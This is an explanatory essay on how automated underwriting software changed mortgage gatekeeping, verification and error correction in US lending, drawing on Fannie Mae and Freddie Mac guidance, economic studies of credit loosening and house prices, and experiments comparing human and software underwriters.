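# What automating gatekeeping and verification does to an institution's ability to correct its errors

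## What do gatekeepers and verifiers do, and how does an institution correct its errors?

Banks, insurers, benefit offices and scientific journals all depend on gatekeepers and verifiers. A gatekeeper is a person or system that decides whether an application, loan or claim goes through, and a verifier is one that checks whether the facts behind the decision are true. Often one employee does both jobs. Gatekeepers and verifiers both make mistakes, so an institution also needs error correction, which means detecting an error, reporting it, repairing it and changing the process that produced it. Software has been taking over both jobs since the 1990s, and American mortgage lending offers a long record of what followed, including the failures of 2007 and 2008.

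### One application on paper

Mortgage underwriting means judging whether a borrower is likely to repay and whether the loan meets the rules of the lender or of the company that will buy it. People did all of this work until the mid-1990s, when automated underwriting systems (software that approves an application or refers it to a person) arrived. Clifford Rossi, a former risk manager at several large mortgage firms, recalled in the trade newspaper American Banker that people judged the borrower, confirmed the income and savings, and carried out a full appraisal. Borrowers hated the delay and the paperwork.

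Mr. Hale, an invented loan applicant, says that he manages a restaurant, earns $9,000 a month and wants to live in a house seventy miles from his job. The loan officer who meets him may notice that he is vague about his duties, or may know that the restaurant opens only four days a week. The application form has no box for either observation. The officer may also earn a commission if the loan closes.

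The underwriter usually doesn't meet Mr. Hale and works from a file containing his application, pay stubs, bank statements, credit report, and appraisal. An underwriter can notice whether the details in these documents are consistent with each other. *Beyond the Guide* (2016), Fannie Mae's quality manual for lenders, lists questions such as whether the income seems consistent with the occupation, whether the borrower would plausibly have these savings, and how far the house is from the job. A distance of seventy miles is a reason to doubt that Mr. Hale will live in the house, and a signed letter promising that he will may not resolve that doubt.

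Gatekeepers use most of their judgment on cases with no obvious answer. In the Boston Fed's *Mortgage Scoring and the Myth of Overrides*, the economist Stanley Longhofer described underwriters as sorting applications into Yes, No and Maybe. The Yes files meet every ideal standard, and nearly all are approved. The No pile is small because hopeless applicants rarely finish applying. Everything else is a Maybe, where the underwriter weighs strengths against weaknesses and looks for mitigating facts. For example, an applicant may have missed several payments because of an illness and since recovered.

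The appraiser goes to the house and can notice a sagging roof, or a "comparable" sale that took place in a much better neighborhood. Some weeks after the loan closes, quality control may pull the file. In quality control, people who did not make the decisions re-examine a sample of finished files. Fannie Mae's *Lender Quality Control Staffing and Outsourcing of the Quality Control Process* (2019) requires them to be independent of the production, underwriting and closing departments. They can get a new record from the employer, the bank or the tax authority. Because they see many files at once, they can also notice when the same branch or appraiser keeps appearing.

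The loan's buyer is the last to check it. Many US lenders sell their mortgages to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy most ordinary US mortgages. These companies pool the loans, sell investors securities that pay out of the borrowers' monthly payments, and guarantee those payments. The lender uses the money from the sale to make new loans. According to Fannie Mae's *Single-Family Credit Risk Management* (2025), the company owns or guarantees about one in four single-family mortgages, totaling $3.6 trillion. The seller promises that each loan meets the rules and has a duty, called repurchase liability, to buy back any loan that breaks those promises. The buyer has never met Mr. Hale or his loan officer, but it can compare thousands of lenders. Fannie Mae (2019) described drawing its own random sample of newly delivered loans and adding others by targeted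 selection.

### What a file can carry

By the time Mr. Hale's loan reaches an investor, the officer's doubt about the restaurant has been lost. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, explain why some knowledge is lost when it is passed on and some is not. Hard information, such as a credit score, is almost always numerical, is easy to store and send, and means the same thing to the person who receives it as to the person who collected it. Soft information depends on who gathered it and in what setting. A lender can produce records showing that a borrower paid bills on time, but cannot fully document that the borrower is honest. Rating honesty from one to five does not solve this, because one officer's three may be another officer's four.

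Forms are also hard to design because people who collect soft information often do not know what it is for until a later decision brings it to mind. An officer who ate at the restaurant last year did not know then that the visit might help verify someone's employment.

Liberti and Petersen treat the distinction between hard and soft information as a continuum, and they describe how soft information can "harden". In the nineteenth century, American credit agencies gathered the opinions of local merchants, lawyers and bankers about a trader and reduced them to two ratings, one for wealth and one for willingness and ability to pay. Merchants lost the context behind those opinions but could now extend credit to strangers in distant cities. The sale of mortgages to investors depends on the same tradeoff.

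### Two wrong decisions, four sources of error

A gatekeeper can make two kinds of error. A wrongful approval lets through a case that should be stopped, and a wrongful refusal stops a case that should go through. Approving Mr. Hale is wrongful if he invented his income, and refusing him is wrongful if he is a sound borrower whose bad year came from an illness. With the same information, a stricter gatekeeper makes fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful refusals. Post-closing quality control samples only loans that the lender made, so applicants the lender turned away never enter the sample.

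Either mistake can come from false inputs, such as a pay stub Mr. Hale forged or an out-of-date credit report. It can also come from poor judgment of true inputs, as when the underwriter counts a one-off bonus as regular income. For appraisals, Fannie Mae's 2016 manual makes the same distinction between misreported property features and debatable condition ratings or choices of comparable sales.

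A bad rule is harder to see, because everyone follows it correctly. In a worked example in Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide* (2023), money given by relatives accounts for 37% of the significant defects in borrowers' assets. One cause is a standard approval condition that doesn't require proof that the donor has the money, so an underwriter who applies it perfectly will still pass bad files.

People also sometimes have a motive to ignore problems. The 2016 manual urges lenders to value a "no" as highly as a "yes" when it stops a defective loan, partly to relieve pressure on underwriters to approve everything. It also describes a habit of responding to a doubtful property value by asking the appraiser for one more comparable sale that supports it.

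Different errors need different remedies. A fresh record from the tax authority exposes a forged pay stub but not a bad rule, since a reviewer who applies the same rule will approve the same file. Repayment data can expose a bad rule, but often years late. A second underwriter may correct a misjudgment. When the error comes from a motive to ignore problems, who pays the reviewer, and for what, matters more than the reviewer's skill.

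### Detect, report, repair, learn

All gatekeepers make mistakes, so much depends on how those mistakes are handled afterward. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) starts from the premise that reliable collective outcomes in populations of AI agents depend on people or systems being able to identify and correct errors, not on eliminating them. Fannie Mae's rules for the lenders that sell it mortgages show what finding and correcting errors involves.

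Error detection starts with a sample. Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires a lender to select loans every month, either a random 10% of its production or a statistically valid sample (95% confidence, 2% precision). The lender must re-examine each randomly selected file in full, add loans where it suspects problems, and finish the cycle within 90 days.

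Fannie Mae's *Lender Quality Control Programs, Plans, and Processes* (2025) requires the lender to report quality control results to its own management every month and to notify Fannie Mae within 30 days of confirming that a loan was ineligible. In one of its examples, which would fit Mr. Hale, the lender obtains tax transcripts showing that the income on the application was wrong.

Repairs are made to individual loans. When discrepancies exceed the permitted tolerances, Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review of Approval Conditions* (2026) directs the lender to run the loan through the underwriting software again with the correct data, or assess it by hand, to decide whether it still qualifies. If it does not, the lender may have to buy it back.

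An institution learns from an error when it prevents the same error in later loans. The 2023 manual works through a case in which undisclosed debts make loans ineligible, asking "why" five times. The loans are ineligible because the ratio of debt to income is wrong, and the ratio is wrong because it leaves out some debts. Those debts are missing because the borrower had not yet opened them when the lender pulled the credit report. The lender did not know about them because the report showed no inquiries from other creditors, and it showed none because it was old. Correcting the ratio repairs only the loan in question, while pulling a fresh report shortly before closing would protect later loans.

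A failure at any step in this sequence wastes the work done at the others. In its 2016 manual, Fannie Mae complained that it "too often" met lenders whose quality control teams gave accurate, timely findings to leaders who then did nothing. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on control over AI systems, argues that an advisory panel may raise awareness and still correct nothing if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment. Slow learning also does damage. During the surge in lending from 2019 to 2022, some lenders began corrective action only after defects had passed their risk thresholds. Fannie Mae warned that this delay could leave them with a stockpile of defective loans.

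If each of the four steps succeeds nine times in ten, and the failures are unrelated, all four succeed only about 66% of the time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-assistance payments, has a similar structure with two steps. Its central case assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so without any other review, 64% of detectable errors get corrected. Perfect flagging would raise that only to 80%. When the simulated agency combines AI flags with ordinary review, failed corrections do more harm than missed flags, because an unflagged case can still be reviewed but a flagged case gets no further review. The percentages are assumptions, but at other values correction would still depend on competent people handling the flagged cases.

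### What a second check is worth

Suppose 100 bad files arrive and the underwriter catches 80. A reviewer who works independently catches 70% of the remaining 20, which is 14, so 6 get past both. That 6% is the product of the two miss rates, 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

That 70% has to be the reviewer's success rate on the files the underwriter missed, which may well be harder to catch than average. A reviewer who reads forged pay stubs the same way the underwriter does will catch the 80 files the underwriter already caught and none of the others, so 20 get through. Most real pairs of checks let between 6 and 20 files through, and the paperwork doesn't show how many, because every file carries two signatures.

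*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue pipeline that computed its published counts along two routes, which differed in programming language, data structure and representation. The routes agreed on seven counts, but three of these were wrong, one overstated more than fourfold, because both routes imported the same set of definitions and those definitions misread the source. Since the rule itself was wrong, recomputing the counts could not expose the error. The first correction still misread two codes, and this went unnoticed until someone read the source's definitions line by line.

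Differences between checkers help, up to a point. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that, with language models as reviewers, one review in a fresh session plus one by a different model caught 56.7% of planted errors. This was more than two fresh-session reviews caught, but it still missed over 40% of the errors.

The example of 100 files overstates how many errors quality control catches, because it assumes the reviewer reads every file. A 10% sample would contain about 2 of the 20 bad files that got past the underwriter, and a reviewer with a 70% success rate would catch one or two. Sampling therefore catches very few of the bad files, but it helps the lender measure its defect rate and learn from its errors. The 2016 manual calculates that a lender making 2,500 loans a month with a 2% rate of critical defects faces 50 possible repurchases every month, and the lender finds out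 that the rate is 2% by reviewing a sample. The measurement is only reliable if the reviewers are accurate, so the buyer checks them as well. Fannie Mae's *Quality Insider* describes exercises that test whether a lender's own reviewers identify and classify defects correctly, and the company extended these exercises to more lenders in 2023.

### The claim and its rival

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that the most serious failures of AI systems not only create errors but also "weaken the human and institutional mechanisms that would have caught errors." People stop doubting output that is fluent and usually right, a tendency close to what psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer formally remains in the process but lacks the time, evidence or authority to disagree. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that firms that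 deplete their human workforce may keep up their output while losing the capacity to recover when something breaks.

This claim needs testing. Kasneci and Kasneci offer a perspective and don't estimate how often such failures happen. They also acknowledge that part of their evidence comes from simulations and other controlled settings.

The opposing view is that software removes more error than it adds. Longhofer argued that scoring models, built on the repayment history of hundreds of thousands of loans, weigh one risk against another more consistently than a person can. On this account, the models approve many applications that would otherwise be uncertain, so underwriters can spend their time on the unusual cases that need them. Longhofer also thought that some applications would always need human judgment. Fannie Mae (2026) makes a similar case for its own system, which applies one set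 of standards across all lenders. The company still permits manual underwriting, but its *Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) directs lenders who want a more precise recommendation to the software.

Both claims can be true of the same institution. In the earlier example, 6 of 100 bad files escaped both the underwriter and the independent reviewer. Suppose software that catches 90 replaces the underwriter. If the reviewer still finds 70% of the remaining 10, only 3 escape. If the reviewer has come to rely on the software's data and finds only 20%, 8 escape, which is more than before even though the software catches more than the underwriter did. The reviewer must find 40% to match the old result. Software that catches 95 would improve on that result even without a reviewer, at least as long as the mix of bad files stays the same.

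## How did software take over mortgage approval, and what happened to lending standards?

Lenders first turned to software because they were short of underwriters. When interest rates fall, homeowners rush to refinance, and in the early 1990s a person had to underwrite each application. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, ran short of qualified underwriters during one refinancing boom, and in 1991 it began building a system that would let each employee handle more loans. By the end of the decade, software had also changed who could get a mortgage, although that hadn't been the main aim. This happened largely because the industry moved from programs that imitated underwriters to programs that predicted defaults.

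### Imitating the underwriter

Countrywide began using CLUES (the Countrywide Loan Underwriting Expert System) in February 1993. Its developers wrote the rules by observing how expert underwriters made decisions. CLUES took selected facts from the application, the credit report and the appraisal, then either approved the loan or passed it to a human underwriter (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner 1995, *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System*). Countrywide could fund an approved loan without further review. By 1995 the system was processing more than 8,500 loans a month in over 300 branches.

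Underwriters' judgment was hard to write down. Their "knockout rules", such as a maximum ratio of debt payments to income, looked easy to program. But underwriters also weighed an application's strengths against its weaknesses, and they could not say exactly how large a down payment made up for exceeding a limit. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) quotes the developers of CLUES, who called the process "intuitive rather than scientific".

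Early systems that imitated underwriters also copied their mistakes. Mortgage defaults are rare, so one underwriter sees too few of them to learn how much a small down payment or a missed car payment matters. Foote and colleagues call these early systems a dead end. They cite an industry professional who recalled that the systems brought speed and consistency, but that by 1995 people seriously questioned their accuracy.

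### Predicting default

Freddie Mac's analysts used records of past loans to estimate how strongly each feature of a loan was associated with default. They built the results into Loan Prospector, which the company piloted with lenders in 1994 and released in February 1995. The formula was secret, but Freddie Mac also produced a one-page scorecard, the Gold Measure Worksheet, for a program that relaxed some of the company's usual limits. The scorecard gives an idea of how such a model trades one risk against another. An underwriter adds up "risk units", and a loan with 15 or fewer meets the standard.

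Foote and colleagues run hypothetical loans through the worksheet. One borrower puts 10% down and would spend more than half of her income on debt payments, which adds 30 units, but her credit score above 790 subtracts 16. Her total is 14, so she passes. Another borrower also puts 10% down but would spend less than a third of his income on debt payments, which adds nothing. His credit score of 640 adds 17, so he fails. Under a traditional limit on debt payments, the first borrower would have failed and the second would have passed.

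Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter in 1995 as well. *Desktop Underwriter* (McDonald, Pepe and colleagues, 1997), a paper by the system's developers, explains that the software reports separately whether a loan meets credit standards and whether it meets the eligibility rules. The developers expected it to standardize how lenders read Fannie Mae's guidelines. The early versions mostly automated the existing guidelines, and only around 1997 did Fannie Mae adopt rules much like Freddie Mac's. So for about two years, some American lenders used software that applied the old rules while others used software that applied new ones.

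### What "accept" and "caution" led to

A lender typed in the details of the borrower, the loan and the property, and Loan Prospector returned a recommendation within minutes. "Accept" meant Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. A loan marked "caution" (or "refer", if it was government-backed) went to a human underwriter, who could still approve it. Some lenders ran every application through one of the systems and had their underwriters read only those it did not accept.

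People therefore read fewer files, and the ones they read were harder. Passmore and Sparks (1997), in *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization*, expected most of the savings to come from applicants with clearly good or clearly bad credit, and little from those in between. Riskier "subprime" borrowers mostly stayed outside the new arrangement. In 2006 the blog Credit Slips, in *Automated Underwriting*, reported that lenders still typically underwrote the weaker grades of subprime loan by hand.

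The software took over gatekeeping well before it took over verification. Passmore and Sparks describe an approval as subject to checks on the borrower's information, and note that income and employment are hard to verify quickly. If Mr. Hale's application gave his income as $9,000 a month, the model used that figure to score him. Somebody at the lender still had to collect the pay stubs, but on an accepted file, no underwriter had to ask whether a restaurant open four days a week would pay its manager that much.

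The loan officer's doubt could still affect what happened to the loan. In Passmore and Sparks's theoretical model, a lender uses cheap scoring and its private knowledge of borrowers to keep the safer mortgages and sell the riskier ones, which still pass the buyer's rules. Fannie Mae's chairman had warned mortgage bankers against doing this in 1995. The model doesn't estimate how often lenders did it, but it describes how they could use soft information against a buyer whose rules consider only hard information.

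Lenders adopted the systems slowly at first because the software, training and links to their other computers cost money, and neither company accepted a decision from the other's system. In the first half of 1997, lenders put less than a quarter of eligible loans through either one. During the refinancing boom of 1998, lenders without automation again had to find underwriters in a hurry. Freddie Mac's vice president for Loan Prospector later said that "manually underwriting every loan is now a distant memory" (Freddie Mac, 2002). The company reported that the system evaluated 38,248 loans in 1995, 2.07 million in 1998 and 7.38 million in 2001.

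### How much the new rules loosened credit

The biggest change was in the allowed debt-to-income ratio, the share of a borrower's gross monthly income that goes to the mortgage and other debts. Manual underwriting guidelines usually kept it below 36%, though underwriters had some discretion. Loan Prospector accepted ratios as high as 72% in some cases. Mr. Hale's gross income is $9,000 a month, so a 36% limit allows him $3,240 in debt payments, while 72% would allow $6,480.

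The best estimate of the effects comes from *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025), a Dallas Fed working paper revised in May 2026. It compares lenders during the period of about two years when the systems had different rules. Nine lenders were initial users of Loan Prospector and seventeen of Desktop Underwriter. Both groups automated at the same time, so any later difference between them should reflect the new rules, not automation itself.

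The comparison would be misleading if lenders more willing to take risks had picked Loan Prospector because it was looser. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that lenders mostly picked the system of the company they already sold loans to. A Fleet Mortgage representative said the lender adopted Desktop Underwriter first because it sold about 60% of its business to Fannie Mae. The economists' results barely change when they replace each lender's actual choice with one predicted from its loan sales in 1992, before either system existed.

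They then compare some 675,000 home purchase loans from 1992 to 1996, always within the same ZIP code, income group, year and type of loan buyer. Their data lack debt-to-income ratios, so they look at loans larger than 2.5 times the borrower's annual income, a threshold that roughly matches the old 36% limit for a household with fairly heavy other debts. Adopting Loan Prospector raised the share of such loans by about 2 percentage points, or about a tenth of the 22% average. The share rose across the income distribution. The increase was close to zero among government-backed loans and loans sold to Fannie Mae, for which other underwriting limits still applied, so lenders' general appetite for risk is unlikely to explain the result.

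House prices then rose faster in ZIP codes where future Loan Prospector users had made up a larger share of lending in 1993. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that a share one standard deviation higher (4.4 percentage points) went with an extra 1.8% rise in house prices over the three years to 1996. Prices in these places had not been moving differently before the rollout. They found no effect when they repeated the exercise with similar lenders that had adopted neither system, and no significant effect for early users of Desktop Underwriter.

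The gain in speed was modest by comparison. The time from application to closing fell by 3.6 days for early Loan Prospector lenders and 3.0 days for early Desktop Underwriter lenders. Refusals came about 11 and 6 days sooner, respectively. Fannie Mae's developers had aimed to cut processing from eight weeks to five days. Evaluating the application was evidently a small part of the work of closing a mortgage, and an institution that saw automation as a way to save time would have been watching the less important of its two effects.

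### Did the software help to cause the housing boom?

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan combine their local estimate with the national spread of the systems and calculate that the new rules could account for 16% growth in US house prices between 1993 and 2005. In an earlier version of their paper, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2018) concluded that the technology did not have large effects on house prices.

Foote and colleagues agree that the software loosened the limit on debt payments. They doubt that looser credit must push up prices, because a renter who can now get a mortgage may buy a home that a landlord was renting out, which leaves the total demand for homes unchanged. They found signs of this in a national survey that returns to the same homes every two years. As homes age, they normally shift from owner-occupied to rental, but this flow reversed in the late 1990s. From 1997 to 1999, a net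 247,000 homes a year went from rental to owner-occupied.

Foote and colleagues also looked at where house prices rose. If lenders had been holding back poorer borrowers, looser rules should have raised prices most in poorer neighborhoods. But until 2002, prices in low-income ZIP codes rose no faster than in richer parts of the same cities. They rose faster after 2002, but they did so again in the 2010s, when credit was tight, so Foote and colleagues don't accept the post-2002 pattern as proof of loose lending.

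Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that this argument depends on lenders having adopted the software as soon as it appeared. Adoption was gradual and jumped only in 1998, and on that timeline the software's spread matches the national trend in house prices more closely. They add that the extra credit went to borrowers at all income levels, so there was no reason to expect prices to rise faster in poorer neighborhoods.

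I think the second part of this reply is stronger, because a comparison by lender can detect something that raises prices in both rich and poor neighborhoods, which a comparison of those neighborhoods would miss. The rental conversions are a good reason to expect a smaller effect, but they don't rule one out. The local figure of 1.8% therefore looks fairly solid. The national figure of 16% is much less solid, since it is based on the assumptions that later adopters had the same effect as the first ones and that local effects add up across a whole country, where heavier borrowing might also have raised interest rates. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan themselves call these strong assumptions. The two sides also disagree less than their main claims suggest, because Foote and colleagues think the technology may have let the boom grow by making it easier for borrowers and lenders to act on optimism about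 prices.

### When is a looser standard a mistake?

The looser rule was not necessarily an error. Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia, earned $19,000 a year and wanted a $105,500 house that would take nearly 45% of her income. Many lenders would have refused her. An automated system approved her in three days, and two Freddie Mac authors cited her case in 1996 as an example of what the technology could do. If borrowers like her repay, the old limit wrongly excluded them, and relaxing it corrected that error.

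There was good evidence for that view. A 1996 Federal Reserve study reported that earlier research had found the initial debt-to-income ratio to be "at best, only weakly related to the likelihood of default". Foote and colleagues explain that borrowers typically default when they suffer a shock such as losing a job and also owe more than the house is worth, so they can't pay off the loan by selling. After a job loss the debt-to-income ratio is enormous whatever it was at the start, so a low initial ratio protects the lender less than a large down payment does.

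Freddie Mac loosened its rules further as repayment records came in, and so corrected mistaken refusals, which few institutions manage to do. In one test batch of about 1,000 loans, the 1995 version of Loan Prospector would have accepted about 45% and the 2000 version more than 87%. The loans that the 2000 version would have accepted still fell seriously behind less often than the batch as a whole. In 2001 the company found that loans on the border between prime and subprime had performed well over several years, and it adjusted the software to accept more of them.

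The same change can still turn out to be a mistake, because the right standard depends on conditions that the rule doesn't control. Suppose a lender relaxes a limit and admits 1,000 borrowers whom it used to refuse. Each good loan earns one unit and each default loses 20. If 30 borrowers default, the lender earns 970 units and loses 600. If house prices fall and 90 of the same borrowers default, the lender earns 910 and loses 1,800 under the same rule.

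Repayment data from good years can't show how loans would perform in a downturn. While house prices are rising, a borrower who loses a job can usually sell the house and pay off the loan, so a loan that would fail in a downturn gets repaid. The border loans that Freddie Mac studied in 2001 had been tested only while prices were rising.

The early evidence may also have covered a different kind of borrower. At first, Loan Prospector generally approved high debt-to-income ratios only when the borrower had an offsetting strength, such as good credit, a large down payment or substantial savings. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that by 1999 both companies appear to have allowed high ratios much more broadly. Evidence that high ratios did little harm among carefully chosen borrowers is weak support for extending them to most borrowers. Outsiders can't easily tell at what point the correction became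 an error, if it did, because the rules were secret.

Finally, a rule that covers enough of the market changes what it measures. The model takes the value of the house as given, but if the rule lifts house prices, the collateral looks safer partly because of the lending and will look less safe when the lending stops. An underwriter at a single bank could ignore this effect, but ignoring it is unsafe in a system that most lenders use.

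### One rule for many lenders

Under manual underwriting, lenders followed common guidelines but interpreted them differently, so they made different mistakes. If ten lenders each have a one in ten chance of badly misjudging a new type of loan, and they judge independently, one of them gets it wrong on average, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same model, with the same one in ten chance of error, the average is still one. But now either all ten are wrong or none are, and the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten.

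Real lenders were never that independent, and two systems are better than one, though less so once their rules had converged.

To look for the effect of shared rules on house prices, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan test whether annual price growth became more closely correlated between two counties when different lenders in them had adopted the same system. They exclude links created by one lender operating in both counties. Their estimate implies that if one Loan Prospector lender has 10% of the market in the first county and a different one has 10% in the second, the correlation rises by 27 percentage points. Most pairs had far weaker links, and a one standard deviation increase in the strength of the link raised the correlation by only about 1 point.

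The timing supports this explanation. Before the systems arrived, prices in counties that would later share one were not unusually likely to move together. Links through Desktop Underwriter had no measurable effect in the data up to 1998 and a small effect when the data were extended to 2003, which is consistent with the new rules mattering more than the software. Still, prices moving together are only indirect evidence about mistakes, since a sound rule would also move many markets at once. The study shows that a change to one system reached many places together, and a bad change would have spread the same way.

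A bad rule is also harder to detect when all lenders share it, because their default rates are similar and the buyer of their loans can't judge the rule by comparing them. If their standards differed, the worst would eventually stand out by its defaults. The lenders couldn't inspect the shared rule themselves either. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac disclosed some of the factors in 2000 after complaints about black boxes, and Freddie Mac listed 14, but they kept the weights private. The advantage of a shared system is that its operator can fix a bad rule for every user in one release, though much depends on whether the operator notices the problem and wants to fix it.

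### The systems today

Lenders used Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system to underwrite around two-thirds of the mortgages made in the United States in 2023, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan. The limits on debt payments remain looser for loans underwritten by software than for those underwritten by people. In 2018, according to Foote and colleagues, Fannie Mae usually capped debt payments at 36% of income for a manually underwritten loan, or 45% if the borrower had good credit and savings, and at 50% for a loan that went through its software, Desktop Underwriter.

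Fannie Mae has dropped its minimum credit score for loans that go through its software, Desktop Underwriter. Its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed the minimum of 620 for new files created on or after November 16, 2025. National Mortgage Professional, in *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025), describes the change as in line with an earlier one at Freddie Mac. Lenders must still request the scores, according to National Mortgage News in *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* (2025).

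Fannie Mae replaced the 620 floor with a minimum credit risk standard based on the software's own evaluation of the borrower's credit, according to its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025). Bill Pulte, the director of the federal agency that oversees both companies, called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", as quoted in Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* (2025). He may be right about its effect on approvals, and the model may well judge borrowers near the line better than a single cutoff did. But a threshold inside the model is much harder to watch than the 620 floor, because any lender, journalist or regulator could see that number and notice when it changed.

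The same announcement made a less publicized change that affects error correction more directly. Lenders must still look for undisclosed debts before closing and count any they find. They must also still recheck the borrower's credit when they review a loan after closing. If they then find a car loan or credit card debt that the borrower concealed and the lender missed, they ordinarily have to work out whether the mortgage still qualified. Fannie Mae no longer requires that step for loans to which Desktop Underwriter has granted relief, provided the lender met the conditions, and it will not enforce the seller's promises about such debts. A reviewer can therefore find and record the error on one of these loans without anyone having to ask whether the loan should have been approved.

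## Do automated underwriters make fewer errors than people?

Automated underwriters usually make fewer errors than people in ordinary years, by a modest margin. Their advantage is largest on complicated applications and where staff have a motive to bend the rules. The evidence from 2020, when the economy changed within weeks, is more favorable to people but much weaker.

Comparing automated underwriters with people is hard because lenders tend to give the easy applications to software and the hard ones to people. If the software's loans default less often, that may be because its borrowers were better. A fair test needs both to judge the same loans, or loans that differ only by chance.

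### The same loans, judged twice

Freddie Mac's researchers compared human and automated underwriting on the same loans. *Automated Underwriting: Friend or Foe to Low-Mod Households and Neighborhoods?* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) describes the test, which Gates and Zorn had first run with a colleague named Perry. The test used the same roughly 1,000 loans on which Freddie Mac compared the 1995 and 2000 versions of its Loan Prospector software. A major lender had made the loans in 1993 and 1994, and Freddie Mac bought them in 1995 under an affordable housing program. Underwriters had rated them by hand. The researchers rated them again with emulated versions of the software and checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001.

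The table sorts the loans by who would have accepted them. A delinquency figure of 1 means a group fell behind as often as the whole batch.

| Who accepted the loan | Share of loans, 1995 software | Delinquency, 1995 software | Share of loans, 2000 software | Delinquency, 2000 software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Software only | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| People only | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
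| Neither | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

When people and software disagreed, the software was right far more often. The loans that only the 1995 version accepted did exactly as well as those that both accepted, so the underwriters' doubts about them added no useful information. The result is even worse for the underwriters when the rows are combined, because their ratings predicted which of these loans would fall behind only about as well as chance. The 51.5% of loans that they accepted fell behind 1.03 times as often as the whole batch, while the loans they marked "caution" fell behind 0.96 times as often.

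The 2000 version applied a looser standard than the 1995 version, and the loans it accepted became delinquent more than three times as often (0.70 against 0.21). That higher rate doesn't mean it was less accurate. It still accepted far more loans than people did, with a lower delinquency rate.

One reason to discount these results is that Freddie Mac employed the researchers and sold the system. The researchers also published only relative delinquency, so a reader can't tell how many borrowers fell behind. Finally, the batch leaves out applicants whom the lender had turned away, so the underwriters get no credit for their clearest refusals.

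Freddie Mac also had the benefit of hindsight when it made the newer software. By 2000, it had seen several years of repayments on loans from this period. The 2003 follow-up has the same problem, because it used the 2002 version to score loans made in 1996 and 1997. Among loans in lower-income neighborhoods, the riskiest tenth by score fell behind on payments roughly 170 times as often as the safest tenth, but many of the outcomes were known before the model was finished. The 1995 version didn't have this advantage, and its results against the underwriters were just as lopsided.

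### A randomized test

A large auto lender later ran a better experiment. In 2013 it introduced software that could replace its underwriters, but it kept the underwriters and assigned each application to one or the other at random, with even odds. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, followed about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to about 140,000 loans.

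The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit than loans approved by people and defaulted 6.8% less often. These are relative differences. The absolute gap in defaults is small, at 1.6 percentage points, which implies that about 23.5% of loans approved by people defaulted, compared with about 22% of those approved by the software. The software also charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of the extra profit came from pricing.

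According to the published abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, people's results got much worse while the software's stayed fairly stable. Jansen and colleagues define a loan's complexity as the expected error in predicting whether it will default. Longhofer had expected people to be most useful on unusual cases.

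Some of the underwriters' errors were probably deliberate. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for risky loans above 125% of the car's value. Lenders compete for customers, so an underwriter who wanted to win a risky borrower's business had a reason to keep the loan just under that limit. Loans approved by people bunched there, and those loans went to riskier borrowers at lower interest rates. After three years, the default rate on loans just under the limit was 8 percentage points, or 38%, lower for those approved by the software than for those approved by people.

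Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines*, reports that the underwriters earned about $41 per contract on average, plus quarterly pay linked to loan performance. Indarte asks whether complex loans are also easier to manipulate. If they are, the underwriters' poor results on those loans may reflect their pay more than their ability, and a lender could fix part of the problem by changing their pay. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the software replaced both the underwriters' judgment and their motives.

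Indarte also wanted to see the characteristics of rejected applicants, which would help confirm that the lender had assigned applications at random. Car loans may suit software unusually well, and an algorithm might do worse in small business lending, where soft information matters more.

Still, this study is the strongest evidence available. Random assignment removes the main reason to distrust such comparisons, and the result agrees with Freddie Mac's even though the lender, the loans and the decade were different. But like most studies that favor the software, it was done in a stable economy.

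### Why a good model can fail

A credit score helps a model predict default because people with high scores have, in the past, been less likely to meet the kind of trouble that leads to default, or better able to survive it. The score itself doesn't prevent default, so a shock can break the connection between high scores and repayment. Suppose Mr. Hale really does manage a restaurant and has an excellent credit score. When the state closes its restaurants in March 2020, his risk of default rises, but his score is the same as it was in February.

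Two things can then go wrong. If every group of borrowers becomes twice as likely to default, the model still ranks applicants correctly, and the lender can respond by raising prices or moving the cutoff. But if restaurant managers with high scores become riskier than nurses with low ones, the ranking is wrong too. The lender then needs new information, such as the borrower's industry, and some idea of how much weight to give it.

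RegReport's *Paper implies 'significant source of risk' for lenders (especially fintechs)* (2020) summarizes research that found failures of this kind in mortgage default models, and not only during the housing boom of the early 2000s. The researchers blamed changes over time in how the usual predictors relate to the later events that trigger default. Traditional statistical models became more stable when trained on data from a wide mix of economic conditions, but machine-learning models generally did not. Lenders may therefore not be able to solve the problem with more data and a more flexible model.

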